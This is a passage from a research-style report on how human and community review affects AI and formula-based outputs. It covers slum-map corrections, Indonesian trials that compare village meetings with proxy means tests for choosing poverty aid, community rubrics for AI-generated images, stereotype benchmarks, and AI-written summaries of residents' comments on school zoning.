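Comparing the original model on the old list with the retrained model on the corrected list would show a rise from 0.75 to 0.92. Retraining contributed only 0.02 of that. The rest came from correcting the list, which showed that the original map was more accurate than it had seemed. That is useful to know, but a planner will see only one more settlement on the new map. The retrained model even scores worse than the original on the old list, because marking a real settlement counts as a mistake there.

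The corrected list may also copy the model's errors. In the IDEAtlas workshops, people looked at the network's output while revising the reference data. If the people in the example had added only the ten squares the model marked and the list lacked, they would have included the two false ones and overlooked the two settlements the model missed. The original model would then score 0.97, although its true score is 0.90.

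Tareke and colleagues compare the network's performance with each version of the reference data, but they do not describe a fixed set of test answers. Kuffer and colleagues do not describe the test that produced the 13 per cent figure. The corrections probably did help, since a network that learns from a list with gaps will learn to overlook similar places. But the published scores don't show how much of any gain came from the corrected training data and how much from new test answers.

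The British project Deep Time, in which volunteers correct a computer-made map of wildlife habitats, measures accuracy against an odd reference. *Human-in-the-Loop AI* (Westcott Wilkins and Wilkins, 2026) reports 88 per cent accuracy in its abstract, but defines this there as the rate of agreement with the machine's output. By that measure, volunteers who approved everything would score 100 per cent, and each mistake they corrected would lower the score. The paper also reports that 60 per cent of map sections were more accurate than the machine in complex habitats such as peatlands, but does not state what was used as the correct answer.

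Errors in reference data can spread to other projects. Karlstad University describes a separate deprivation model whose developers tested it in Nairobi against settlement boundaries from IDEAtlas and the IDEAMAPS Network. If those boundaries omit a settlement, a model that finds it will score lower. *A framework for assessing the quality of spatial data* (Campomanes V, Kuffer and colleagues, 2026) calls for the makers of reference data to report its likely failures and uncertainties, which would at least warn the next user.

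### Who the IDEAtlas users were

IDEAtlas attributes its corrections to users, who include local and national governments, NGOs, community members, academics and private companies. Tareke and colleagues do not separate the corrections by who made them. If most came from planners, the higher scores would be evidence for professional review but little evidence about residents' corrections.

The project surveyed 21 users about their needs and agreed with them on a target of 70 to 80 per cent accuracy. The University of Twente puts the network's accuracy at around 80 per cent in cities where informal settlements look distinct from other neighbourhoods, so it meets the target in these easier cases.

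Tareke and colleagues also report that half of the participants already use the maps and that more than 95 per cent of users are satisfied with the website, but they do not say how many people either figure is based on. If the same 21 people answered, 11 current users and 20 satisfied ones would match these percentages. With so few answers, the true share of current users could easily be 30 or 70 per cent. People who attend a project's workshops are also more likely than others to use its maps, and users can be satisfied with the website even if the boundaries it shows are wrong.

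### Settlements missing from Argentina's registry

The strongest evidence that IDEAtlas finds real settlements comes from Buenos Aires. Its map showed new informal settlements that were missing from Argentina's national registry of *barrios populares*, or working-class informal neighbourhoods. According to Tareke and colleagues, the registry's field teams then checked them on the ground and updated their records.

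The visits were necessary because satellite images cannot show everything in the registry's definition. The registry's own presentation, RENABAP's *Registro Nacional de Bairros Populares*, defines such a neighbourhood as at least eight families living close together without regular title to the land, and without formal access to two of three services: water, sewerage and electricity. The registry's teams survey neighbourhoods street by street and interview people who know them well, preferably community leaders or long-standing residents. Residents take part in the check by answering an official's questions, but they do not vote on a map.

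Tareke and colleagues do not report how many of the marked places were settlements, so the map's precision in this test is unknown. Its recall is also unknown, unless the teams also searched places left blank on the map.

Registered families can get a certificate that proves their address and lets them apply for public services, and a 2018 law suspended evictions from registered neighbourhoods for 14 years. To qualify, a settlement must have existed by a cut-off date, which was the end of 2018 (Boletín Oficial, the official gazette) until a government decree moved it to the end of 2021 (El Cronista, 2023). Residents of a settlement founded in 2022 would therefore get no certificate, even if a satellite map correctly identified it.

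### What human checking adds to AI-drawn roads

Several of these models take their roads from OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers. AI systems now trace roads from satellite images, and volunteers check the results before adding them to the map. *AI-assisted mapping*, an article from HeiGIT, a geoinformation institute in Heidelberg, describes experiments by the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, which organises mapping for aid work. AI made the mappers faster, but faster mapping did not automatically produce better data, and much of the improvement came when people refined the roads and added detail.

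HeiGIT adds that it is unclear whether the checkers fix errors, introduce new ones or simply approve what they see. To find out, its researchers gave AI-drawn roads to 37 student mappers from two universities in Ghana and recorded every change to the shape of a road. Some students worked on their own areas, while others unknowingly received the same area as another student so that the researchers could compare their edits. The students also rated the AI's quality and their own confidence. The article gives no results yet.

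The comparison between students will show how consistent they are, which is useful but does not measure accuracy, because two people can make the same mistake. The experiment also cannot show whether local people check better than strangers, since all the students worked on regions they knew at least partly. Each area covered about 7,885 square kilometres, more than 11 times the size of Nairobi, so the students must have judged many of the roads from images, as a stranger would.

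Whether local knowledge helps probably depends on what people are checking. For a project in Dar es Salaam, users of the MapSwipe app marked street photographs that showed piles of waste, and researchers trained a program on their answers. HeiGIT's *Filling In The World Map With Street-Level Imagery and Deep Learning* reports a precision of 0.87 to 0.98 for that program. A pile of rubbish in a photograph looks much the same to someone in Tanzania or Germany. But images may not show the queue at a tap, or that a clinic closes when its only midwife is away. This is a reason to expect residents to do better than remote volunteers on water and health care, with little difference on building outlines. None of these projects has tested this.

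### A comparison that could settle the question

A proper test would compare the same model with and without residents' corrections, and score both versions on field data that neither had used. Before residents made any corrections, surveyors who had not seen the map would visit a random sample of squares in each city and record facts such as road surfaces, waiting times at taps and the price of a container of water. The modellers would keep these squares out of training and leave a gap between them and the corrected squares, because neighbouring squares are so alike that correcting one partly reveals the conditions in the next.

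The modellers would then train three versions of the network on the same satellite images. The first would use only the city's original data. The second would add residents' corrections to that data, and the third would instead add an equal number of corrections by trained outsiders who worked only from images. If both sets of corrections helped equally, the benefit would come from having more or cleaner examples, but if the residents' set helped more, local knowledge would be the likely reason.

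Field measurements cannot determine what counts as deprived, so the surveyors could also ask other residents, who had never seen the map, to rate the test squares. If a version of the map improved against those ratings but not against the measurements, it would reflect the residents' definition of deprivation more closely but be no more accurate about roads or water.

The sample would need to be larger than the roughly 200 squares per city on which Hafner and colleagues tested the informality model. Suppose the corrected version is right and the original wrong on 10 per cent of all squares, and the reverse is true on 5 per cent. The corrected version is then five points more accurate. With 200 test squares, the margin of error on that difference is also about five points, so chance could explain the result. With 1,000 squares, the margin falls to a little over two points. Surveyors would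 have to visit 1,000 squares in each city, fewer than people in Kano alone voted on in 2025.

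## What happens when villagers, instead of a formula, decide who is poor?

Aid programmes have already run similar tests, with households instead of map squares. Researchers measured households' living standards, then randomly assigned villages either to choose aid recipients at a public meeting or to use a statistical score. Random assignment made the two groups of villages alike on average, so a large difference between them afterwards probably came from the selection method.

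The score in these trials comes from a formula, not modern AI, and anyone who knew the weights could work it out with a calculator. It is still an automated judgement, and the people it affects can dispute it for the same reasons they might dispute a map. The data about a house may be wrong, or the formula may measure something other than what villagers mean by poverty.

### How the formula works

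Governments in poorer countries seldom know what people earn, because most work informally and have no records that an official could check. A proxy means test therefore predicts a household's consumption, roughly the value of what it eats and uses, from traits that a visitor can see. Statisticians take an existing survey that recorded both and calculate the weights that predict consumption best:

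Predicted consumption per person = starting amount + sum of (weight × trait)

Suppose the starting amount is 400,000 rupiah a month, a motorbike adds 80,000, an earth floor subtracts 60,000 and each child subtracts 30,000. A family with a motorbike, an earth floor and two children scores 400,000 + 80,000 − 60,000 − 60,000 = 360,000. Officials visit every household, calculate its score and pay the households with the lowest scores. If the mother falls ill and stops earning, the score stays the same as long as the family keeps the motorbike.

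In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested a formula in Indonesia that used 49 traits, including wall type, roof type and the education of the household's head, with different weights for each district. On average, the formula explained 48 per cent of the variation in consumption.

Such a formula makes two kinds of mistake:

Exclusion error = poor households left out / all poor households

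Inclusion error = non-poor households chosen / all non-poor households

About 35 of every 100 households in the Indonesian trial were poor. Where the formula decided, it left out about 18 of those 35 and chose about 12 of the other 65. That gives an exclusion error (the share of the poor left out, or 1 minus recall) of about 52 per cent and an inclusion error (the share of the non-poor chosen) of about 18 per cent. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, 2025) instead defines inclusion error as the share of recipients who are not poor. By that definition, the same list has an inclusion error of about 41 per cent, or 12 of the 29 households chosen, so figures from different studies may not be comparable.

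### Ranking the neighbours on a string

Indonesia's government had a practical reason to look for a better way to identify the poor. The World Bank estimates that in 2005–2006, 45 per cent of the money in the government's main cash programme went to households that were not poor, while 47 per cent of the poor got nothing from it. Protests about the lists of recipients became so heated that more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part in the programme.

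Alatas and colleagues ran their trial in 640 villages in late 2008 and early 2009, using one neighbourhood in each. Households on the final list of the poor received a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. In some neighbourhoods, officials went from door to door and applied the formula. In others, a facilitator invited people to a meeting and spent 15 minutes helping them list the signs of poverty. The facilitator then hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest households and the other for the best off. The facilitator held up cards naming two households and asked which was better off. People placed every household on the string this way, which took about an hour and 40 minutes for an average of 54 households. They knew that the poorest would get the money, but not how many payments there would be.

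The remaining neighbourhoods used a hybrid method. They held the same meeting, but officials then visited the lowest-ranked households, one and a half times as many as could be paid, and used the formula to choose among them. The hybrid was meant to draw on villagers' local knowledge while using the formula to stop them from favouring their friends.

In the next table, the figures for the two kinds of meeting are the formula's results plus the estimated difference. A household counts as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices.

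| | Formula | Community meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods | 209 | 214 | 217 |
| All households wrongly chosen or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Exclusion error | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Inclusion error | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Very poor households left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Complaints in the comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Households that people wanted to add to the list | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
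| Neighbourhood heads who found the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Administrative cost per village | $146 | $65 | $166 |

The meetings made slightly more mistakes than the formula, mostly by including households just above the poverty line, but did about as well with the very poor. Alatas and colleagues also simulated a more typical programme, which paid recipients about $10 a month. In the simulation, the formula cut the poverty rate from 33.9 to 31.5 per cent and the meetings cut it to 32.0 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

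People were clearly happier with the meetings. The heads' answers are the weakest evidence of this, because they had helped to organise the meetings, but the anonymous complaint cards and the interviews with households point the same way. (The household interviews took place only in Central Java.)

The hybrid made as many mistakes as the meetings alone and cost the most, and households were hardly more satisfied with it than with the formula alone. At the start of each hybrid meeting, the facilitator had announced that officials would check the poorest households before settling the list. Asking people for their judgement and then letting a formula overrule it won little of the approval that the meetings alone earned, which matters for anyone designing a validation procedure.

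Tiredness may explain some of the meetings' mistakes. Villagers considered the households in random order, and the first household was about six percentage points less likely to be wrongly chosen or left out than the last, though this difference could be due to chance. At the start of a meeting, villagers did at least as well as the formula. A resident who rates more than a hundred map squares in one sitting may tire in the same way.

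### What villagers meant by "poor"

The formula's lead depends on using consumption as the measure of poverty. Before the trial, interviewers asked eight households in each neighbourhood to rank one another privately and place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. Alatas and colleagues compared each method's ranking with these answers and with measured consumption. In the next table, 1 means two rankings put households in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

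| Agreement with | Formula | Community meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Households' views of their own position | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The second row is weak evidence by itself, since a meeting of neighbours should reflect what neighbours think. The last row is better evidence, because each household judged its own circumstances and the meetings still matched those judgements more closely than the formula did.

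Villagers' private rankings contained information about consumption that the formula lacked. Among households with the same formula score, villagers tended to rank those that consumed less as poorer. Their rankings also differed from consumption in consistent ways. If a widow's household and a married couple's household consumed the same amount per person, the meeting placed the widow's about six places nearer the poor end in a neighbourhood of 54. The formula made almost no such adjustment. Meetings treated large families as better off than small ones with the same consumption per person, presumably because people who live together share some costs. They also ranked relatives of local leaders as richer than their consumption implied, perhaps because such families can get help in a bad year.

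Villagers seem to have judged how well a household could cope in future as well as how it was living that month. *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance* (Follett and Henderson, 2022) summarises a study in Burkina Faso that supports this. At first, the formula identified households with low consumption better than communities did, but a year later the communities' original lists matched consumption at that point better than the formula's did.

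The meetings' extra mistakes are therefore mistakes by the government's definition. If a programme is meant to top up the budgets of people who consume least today, that definition is right and the formula is slightly better. But if it is meant to protect people who could not recover from a bad harvest or an illness, the widow may have the stronger claim, and leaving her out would then be the mistake. The trial can measure how much the two definitions differ, but it can't show which one a programme should use.

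Villagers' satisfaction can't settle which method is better, because a majority might be content to leave out a minority it dislikes. Alatas and colleagues looked for this bias and found the opposite. Meetings ranked households from ethnic minorities as slightly poorer than others with the same consumption, which made them more likely to be paid.

### Did local leaders favour their own?

The usual objection to community decisions is elite capture, in which powerful people steer benefits to themselves, their relatives and their friends. To test for it, Alatas and colleagues opened half of the meetings to everyone and limited the other half to at most seven people chosen by the neighbourhood's head. About 48 per cent of households attended the open meetings and 18 per cent attended the closed ones, but the error rates were the same. Leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points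 less likely to get the money when a meeting chose the recipients than when the formula was used.

Satisfaction did not differ between open and closed meetings either. People's approval therefore can't have come mainly from attending. They may have preferred the resulting list, or liked knowing that someone local had drawn it up, and the trial could not fully separate the two. (A later section looks at experiments in which people correct a system themselves.)

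Leaders have little reason to cheat over three dollars, so the result might not hold for larger sums. The same team later tested a programme worth hundreds of times as much, also in Indonesia, and again found no sign that leaders' families got more than their consumption justified, even when leaders decided among themselves. But Follett and Henderson list studies that found elite capture in China, Ethiopia, India, Malawi and Tanzania. They also cite an experiment in Niger where people were less satisfied with community selection when they believed that someone had manipulated it for personal gain. So the approval that Indonesian meetings earned probably depends on people believing that the process is honest, and a city that copied the method would need to check for favouritism.

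### When villagers edit the government's list

Ranking everybody from scratch is not quite validation, because the villagers never see the formula's answer. The larger Indonesian trial came closer. *Targeting the poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) describes this trial, which 600 villages joined in 2011, when the government was extending a programme that paid very poor families with children about $150 a year for six years. In 200 of the villages, the facilitator started the meeting with cards naming the poorest households in an official 2008 poverty census, enough to fill about three-quarters of the places. The villagers set aside families who had moved away or did not meet the programme's conditions, such as having a young child, and then suggested others who deserved a place.

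In half of the 200 villages, the remaining families from the census stayed on the list, and villagers could only add names. In the other half, villagers ranked the old and new names together and could push census families off the list. No official checked the result.

Letting villagers remove names seems to have helped a little. The odds of a mistake were about 10 per cent lower where they could do this, but the uncertainty ranges from 36 per cent lower to 25 per cent higher, so it may have had no effect. The trial also can't show how much the editing improved the original 2008 list, which is what people running a mapping project would most like to know. No village in the trial used that list unedited, because officials in the comparison villages collected new data and calculated new scores.

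The edited lists were less accurate than those new scores. The odds of a mistake were about 37 per cent higher, and a household that was not very poor had about twice the odds of getting a place. This is partly because the community lists were longer. They covered 7.7 per cent of the surveyed households, compared with 4.3 per cent for the formula's lists, and a longer list will usually include more people who don't qualify. It should also miss fewer who do, but the trial found no clear improvement there. Whatever the method, about 80 per cent of the very poor households in the survey did not get a place.

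Satisfaction again moved in the opposite direction from accuracy. Asked whether they wanted the same method used again, people in the community villages averaged 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 in the formula villages. Those averages exclude people with no opinion, who made up about two-thirds of people in the formula villages and just under half in the community villages. Many people in the formula villages may not have known how the officials chose, and those with a view may have been unusually pleased or angry. In a third group of 200 villages, households had to apply in person and pass the formula's test. This found poorer recipients than the usual procedure, but people were less satisfied with it. Accuracy by the government's measure and public approval can evidently move in opposite directions for reasons unrelated to meetings.

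### From a trial to eight million households

In 2020 the Indonesian government needed to reach people who had become poor because of the pandemic and were missing from its existing lists, which were based mainly on data from 2015. *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues) describes how the government asked villages to identify them. Each village head appointed a committee of at least three people, who went round the neighbourhoods listing poor households that received no other aid. A public meeting with the elected village council then "reviewed and certified the list".

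This certification had real force because it led to payments. But villagers certified a list their own committee had drawn up, and they could not remove anyone already on the government's programmes. In effect, the country adopted the version in which communities can add names but not remove them.

| | First trial | High-stakes trial | National programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to a household | $3 | Almost $1,000 over six years | Up to $186 over six months |
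| Households that communities chose | About 3,900 | About 6,300 | More than 8 million |
| Fall in the odds of selection if consumption doubles | 59% | 68% | 38% |
| How much more recipients consumed than a formula's choices | 6% | 10% | 13% |

Communities favoured poorer households in every case. The national programme looks weaker partly because many of the very poorest were already getting other aid and could not be chosen. Across all programmes in rural areas, households that consumed twice as much had 56 per cent lower odds of receiving aid, and recipients consumed only 5 per cent more than the households a formula would have selected. Even that comparison favours the formula, because Sumarto and colleagues simulated the formula with survey data from just before the programme began. The government had no such data for most households, and its real alternative was a list several years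 old.

In all three cases, widows had better odds of being selected than others with the same consumption, so villagers still applied a broader idea of poverty when the stakes were higher and when there were no trained facilitators. In the first trial, people shown a list from a meeting wanted to make fewer changes than people shown the formula's list. Sumarto and colleagues found no such difference in the high-stakes trial, although people in the community villages still said they were more satisfied. Nobody measured satisfaction with the national programme in a way that allows the same comparison.

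### A formula that learns from villagers' rankings

Meetings take up people's time, and some may find it humiliating to hear neighbours discuss how poor they are. Follett and Henderson propose holding meetings in a sample of villages and using the results to build a formula for the rest. An ordinary proxy means test picks the weights that best predict consumption. Theirs picks the weights that best reproduce the order in which villagers placed households:

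Household's position = sum of (weight × trait) + random variation

If villagers in the sample consistently rank widows as poorer than couples with similar houses and belongings, the formula gives widowhood a weight that makes a household score as poorer. Officials then use the formula to score households in villages that held no meeting, based on traits they can verify.

The method can also reduce favouritism. Suppose people in the sample villages rank leaders' relatives as poorer than their houses and belongings would suggest. Researchers can include "related to a leader" as a trait when they train the model, so that it attributes the difference to that trait, and then set the trait to zero when scoring households. This only works if the researchers know who is related to whom, and it doesn't correct for favours to friends or customers.

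Follett and Henderson tested the model on the first Indonesian trial and on 58 communities in Burkina Faso, where local informants had ranked households for a discount on health insurance. The model's weights differed sharply from those of a consumption formula. In Burkina Faso, owning a bullock clearly raised a household's position in villagers' wealth rankings but hardly affected its predicted consumption.

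| | Burkina Faso | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Communities' choices missed by picking at random | 80% | 70% |
| Communities' choices missed by the new model | 41% | 26% |
| Consumption-poor households missed by an ordinary formula | 57% | 30% |

These are the results with the most training data. Follett and Henderson conclude that their model beats the proxy means test even by the test's own standard, but the last two rows describe different tasks. Villagers' rankings may be easier to predict than consumption, because villagers also look at roofs and cattle, while memory lapses and unusual months affect consumption surveys. The lower figure doesn't show that the new model would find more people with low consumption.

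It also doesn't show that people would accept the result. A family in a village without a meeting would get a score based on how people in other villages judge poverty. That score may suit the family better than one from a consumption formula, but nobody in its own village would have reviewed it.

### Machine learning still needs a definition of poverty

Newer systems use phone records or satellite images, which can save officials from visiting every house. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) found that phone records could identify the ultra-poor households eligible for a programme in Afghanistan nearly as accurately as survey measures of consumption or wealth.

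*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares targeting by phone records with a proxy means test and community selection. In Bangladesh, researchers surveyed 5,000 households in a project to pay $300 each to the 22,000 poorest. In Togo, groups of 12 to 25 residents in 180 neighbourhoods picked the poorest fifth. The proxy means test was the most accurate of the three methods. Phone records were better value when a programme had a small budget relative to the number of households it had to screen, because house visits would have used up much of the money. But accuracy was again measured by consumption, which favours methods built to predict consumption over residents who may have judged poverty by something else.

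Better algorithms do not remove this problem. In Indonesia, Gonzales Martinez and Cooray cut exclusion errors from 28 per cent with standard machine learning to 20 per cent by taking account of which districts border one another. But they define the poor as the 40 per cent of households that spend least per person. They would therefore count it as correct to exclude a widow who spends slightly more than the cutoff, even if her neighbours considered her poor.

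Which places count as poor can depend heavily on how poverty is defined. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) trained a model on phone and satellite data from 2013 to find the poorest of Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative divisions. The model found 83 per cent of the poorest quarter, as measured by an index of housing, assets and services from the 2012 census. But when the researchers ranked larger districts by the same index, the bottom 25 included only 17 of the 25 poorest by consumption, so even a model that matched the index perfectly would have missed the other eight.

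The index matters most in cities. All 1,925 divisions that Algama and colleagues labelled as poor for training were rural, so the model had no examples of urban poverty to learn from. If residents of a poor city neighbourhood told the modellers that the map was wrong, their correction would count as an error against the index. The modellers would have to change the index before the correction could improve the map's score.

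## How do groups check the pictures, texts and summaries that AI makes of them?

People can check a deprivation map by looking at the road, or a poverty score by measuring what the household consumes, but no field survey can show whether a picture of a saree is right or whether a summary captures what a town thinks about its schools. The picture is right if the people who wear such sarees would accept it, so the group's own standards have to serve as the reference data. Those standards are mostly unwritten. Somebody has to write them down before anyone can apply them to thousands of pictures, and members of the group won't agree on all of them.

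### From workshop comments to scoring rules

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026), people from three communities judged AI-generated pictures of six objects. Ten blind and low-vision people in Britain judged pictures of a guide cane and a braille notetaker, a device for writing and reading braille. Nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu judged pictures of the Pallanguzhi, a board game, and the Mridangam, a drum. Eight people from Kerala judged pictures of the white and gold Kasavu saree and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.

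In hour-long online workshops, participants reviewed a mix of AI-generated pictures and real photographs, and said whether each one could represent the object to the general public, and why. A facilitator read blind participants a description of each picture, and a sighted friend or relative of their choice could add what they saw. Participants then listed the features that matter most.

The researchers turned these comments into a rubric for each object, a list of five to ten yes-or-no criteria. A picture passes only if it meets all of them. Every group was concerned about whether the object would work and whether people might mistake it for something else. Braille has to be readable by touch, for example, and the drum needs its leather straps for tuning. Participants also rejected canes that looked like walking sticks, which mostly sighted people use, and one person from Kerala said of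 the saree that "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree".

Johnson and colleagues left out of their rubric any feature that participants strongly disagreed about. Some participants accepted a cane with red tape on it and others did not, so the rubric doesn't mention tape. This makes the rubric easier to apply, but it can exclude a standard that matters a great deal to a few members (the next section covers such disagreements).

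### What a model-written rubric got wrong

For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for the braille notetaker was the furthest from the participants':

| Feature | GPT-4o's rubric | Rubric from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Like an electronic notepad | A thin rectangular box |
| Screen | Has a screen or display for visual feedback | Must not look like a laptop or calculator with a screen |
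| Braille | Rows of raised dots | Raised dots in cells two columns wide and three or four rows high |
| Keyboard | Ordinary keyboard or braille keys | Ordinary keyboard, or three or four braille keys on each side of a space bar, in a straight line |

A picture of a gadget with a screen and rows of raised dots that don't form braille cells could pass GPT-4o's rubric, though no blind person could read the dots. An accurate picture of a notetaker without a screen would fail. A developer who relied on that rubric would push the model towards less accurate pictures.

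GPT-4o did better on the saree, although it allowed silk where participants insisted on cotton. It required the guide cane to have a red band near the bottom. The researchers had learned in the workshops that a red band often means the user is both deaf and blind, so most canes should not need one.

A 2026 model may well contain the information that a braille notetaker needs no screen, but more information would not settle every question. Not all real notetakers have braille keys, but the blind participants preferred pictures that showed them, partly because such pictures help make the case for more public funding for accessible technology, which they want. Only the group can make this choice about how it appears in public. The final rubric accepts either kind of keyboard, so this preference did not affect the scores.

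To save effort with other objects, Johnson and colleagues suggest first asking members to look over a model-written rubric, and holding full workshops only if they find serious mistakes. The risk is that people will accept more of a ready-made list than they would have written themselves, as the online workers did when they saw a language model's suggested labels.

### Did the scores match the group's judgement?

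When the researchers applied the rubrics to the workshop pictures, the results matched the majority of participants on 90 per cent of the 20 pictures of canes and notetakers and 83 per cent of the 64 pictures of Indian objects. The researchers acknowledge that this is a weak test, because the rubrics came from comments on those same pictures. The majority also rejected most of the pictures, so a rubric that rejected everything would have matched them on 75 per cent of the first set and 70 per cent of the second. The drum's rubric rejected all 16 of its pictures, and it reached 88 per cent agreement because the majority had rejected 88 per cent of them. Participants disagreed with one another on about a third of all the pictures, so no rubric could have matched everyone.

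The researchers then generated 50 new pictures of each object with five image models. The researcher who had led the workshops on an object scored its pictures by hand, and GPT-4o scored them with the same rubric. The last column, calculated from the researchers' scores, shows the agreement GPT-4o would have reached by rejecting every picture.

| Object | Passed by the researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if GPT-4o rejected all |
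|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

Agreement was around 80 per cent, but GPT-4o did better than simply rejecting every picture only on the cane. By the researcher's scoring, only about a quarter of the notetaker pictures that GPT-4o passed met the rubric. It was worst at judging the details that the blind participants had supplied. For example, it found valid braille cells in 66 per cent of the pictures, while the researcher found them in 10 per cent.

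People who had missed the workshops also had trouble with the written rules. A second researcher scored the same pictures and agreed with the first on only 64 per cent of the pictures of canes, but on at least 88 per cent for every other object. The second researcher read a rule against "heavy embellishments" on the saree as a ban on all decoration, whereas the workshop participants had accepted patterns woven into the gold border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the cloth. Example pictures next to each rule would probably help both human and automated scorers.

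The pass rates are already out of date, since four of the five image models are from 2023 or 2024. The newest, OpenAI's GPT Image-1 from 2025, drew nine acceptable canes out of ten and the only four acceptable notetakers, but no acceptable boat. Later models are probably better, and anyone can test them with the same rubrics.

Participants could say that a picture should not represent their culture, and the rubric included that judgement. But they attended only one workshop, the researchers chose the final criteria, and no company had agreed to withhold pictures that failed them. Johnson and colleagues describe the method as consultation, a middle rung of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation.

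### Tests that members can edit

In some projects, community members can remove items from the test. *WinoQueer-NL* (Beuk and Spanakis, 2026) presents a Dutch test of whether language models have absorbed stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. Its sentences come in pairs that differ only in the group they name. In one pair, the first sentence describes Daan as gay and confused, and the second describes him as heterosexual and confused. If a model gives the first sentence a higher probability, it has favoured the stereotype. A score of 50 per cent over many pairs means the model has no overall preference.

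The stereotypes came from an American test, and some might not be relevant in the Netherlands. Four Dutch speakers who are LGBTQ+ first checked 177 translated phrases, and the researchers dropped six that were unnatural, ungrammatical or nearly identical to others. Then 43 Dutch queer people each received 30 of the remaining 171 at random and said whether they recognised each stereotype as relevant in the Netherlands, regardless of whether they thought it was true. The researchers removed the 26 stereotypes that fewer than 30 per cent of respondents recognised, not counting those who were unsure. They also added 22 that respondents had come across, such as the claims that queer people have blue hair or are unfit to be parents.

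Members could reject an item, but only six to nine people judged each one, so a single answer could decide the result. If two people say yes and five say no, the yes share is 29 per cent and the stereotype is removed. If one of those five is unsure instead, the yes share rises to 33 per cent and the stereotype stays. For the additions, one person's report was enough, which Beuk and Spanakis accept is a weaker check.

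On average, the models tested favoured the stereotype in about 50 per cent of pairs, which looks neutral, but some favoured it in up to 97 per cent of the pairs about transgender people and in as few as 6 per cent of those about gay people. Many of these models are small or several years old, so the figures are weak evidence about current chatbots.

Two projects collected stereotypes from people in African countries. *SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026) gathered 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 native languages through telephone interviews in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The interviews were held in people's native languages, an approach that suits places where much knowledge passes by word of mouth. *AfriStereo* (2025) started with 1,163 stereotype pairs from surveys in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria, then added 3,917 synthetic pairs with human validation. More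 than three-quarters of the test did not come directly from respondents, so how well it reflects their experience depends on who validated the synthetic pairs.

Wikipedia editors have had more control over such a test than any of these respondents. Wikipedia uses AI tools to flag edits that may damage an article, and editors then decide whether to undo them. In an older system for evaluating the tools, only one editor labelled each example. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) built *Wikibench*, a system in which editors choose the examples, label them individually, discuss them and agree on a shared label. The system keeps the individual labels, so developers can see where editors disagreed as well as what they agreed on. In a field study, editors also rewrote the label definitions and the rules for which edits to include.

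The editors could decide what counts as a right answer, while the Dutch respondents could only vote on a list. A tool that scores badly on the editors' test will stay in use unless someone with the authority to remove it does so.

### Stories made from residents' comments

Readers have more evidence for checking a summary of people's opinions than for checking a picture, because the original comments exist. They can look up whether people said what the summary attributes to them. But a summary can mislead even when every comment in it is genuine, and the people who wrote the comments are well placed to notice.

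Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, summarised comments in a bitter dispute over school zones. A US district with about 50,000 students was considering its first big change in a generation to the boundaries that decide which school a child attends. From surveys and recorded meetings, the researchers took 2,480 comments that described personal experiences. Language models from 2024 sorted these into themes and wrote 190 short stories. Each story combined several comments on one theme into a first-person account by an invented student, parent or staff member, and linked to those comments.

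The stories then went through a mainly professional review by the research team, which included district staff and consultants hired by the district. The team dropped 66 stories, edited 44 and left 80 as they were. The district published the remaining 124 in February 2025.

It also showed that a story can have a convincing voice without having correct citations. Three members of the team independently judged each of 20 AI-written stories. They found the narrator believable in 97 per cent of their judgements but the citations correct in only 55 per cent, and they often disagreed about the citations. Before publication, the team had time to check citations only in selected stories, such as those with a surprising claim.

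Readers of the website could open the original comments, report a faulty citation, rate each story or say what was missing, but few did. In the 1,675 visits that lasted at least three seconds, readers used the citations about 12 per cent of the time and rated a story 3 per cent of the time. The form for missing points received one response in four months. Overney and colleagues describe no story that changed because of a reader's report, so in practice residents rated the stories more than they corrected them.

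### What the 21 interviewees said about human editing

The researchers also interviewed 21 people from the district, mostly parents and staff. Each read two stories, guessed how the team had produced them, and then learned that the team had used AI. Seventeen found the stories and citations authentic, and eight had doubts (some people expressed both views). One parent objected to the invented narrator, saying, "we've just created an avatar parent."

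Most accepted the use of AI because there were so many comments to read, and several were reassured that people had reviewed and edited the results. "It's a tool. It's not a replacement," one said. Many were happy for AI to tag, group and flag comments, but wanted people to make the final decisions about analysis and wording. Five criticised the use of AI, including a staff member who didn't trust it with something so important.

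The actual process only partly respected that line. People did decide which stories to publish, but about 65 per cent of the published stories kept the model's wording throughout. Someone who approved because "humans edited it" may have imagined more editing than took place. The interviewees had also volunteered to give further feedback and were talking to the team that made the stories, so they may have been kinder than other residents. (A later section covers surveys on how people react to news of human review.)

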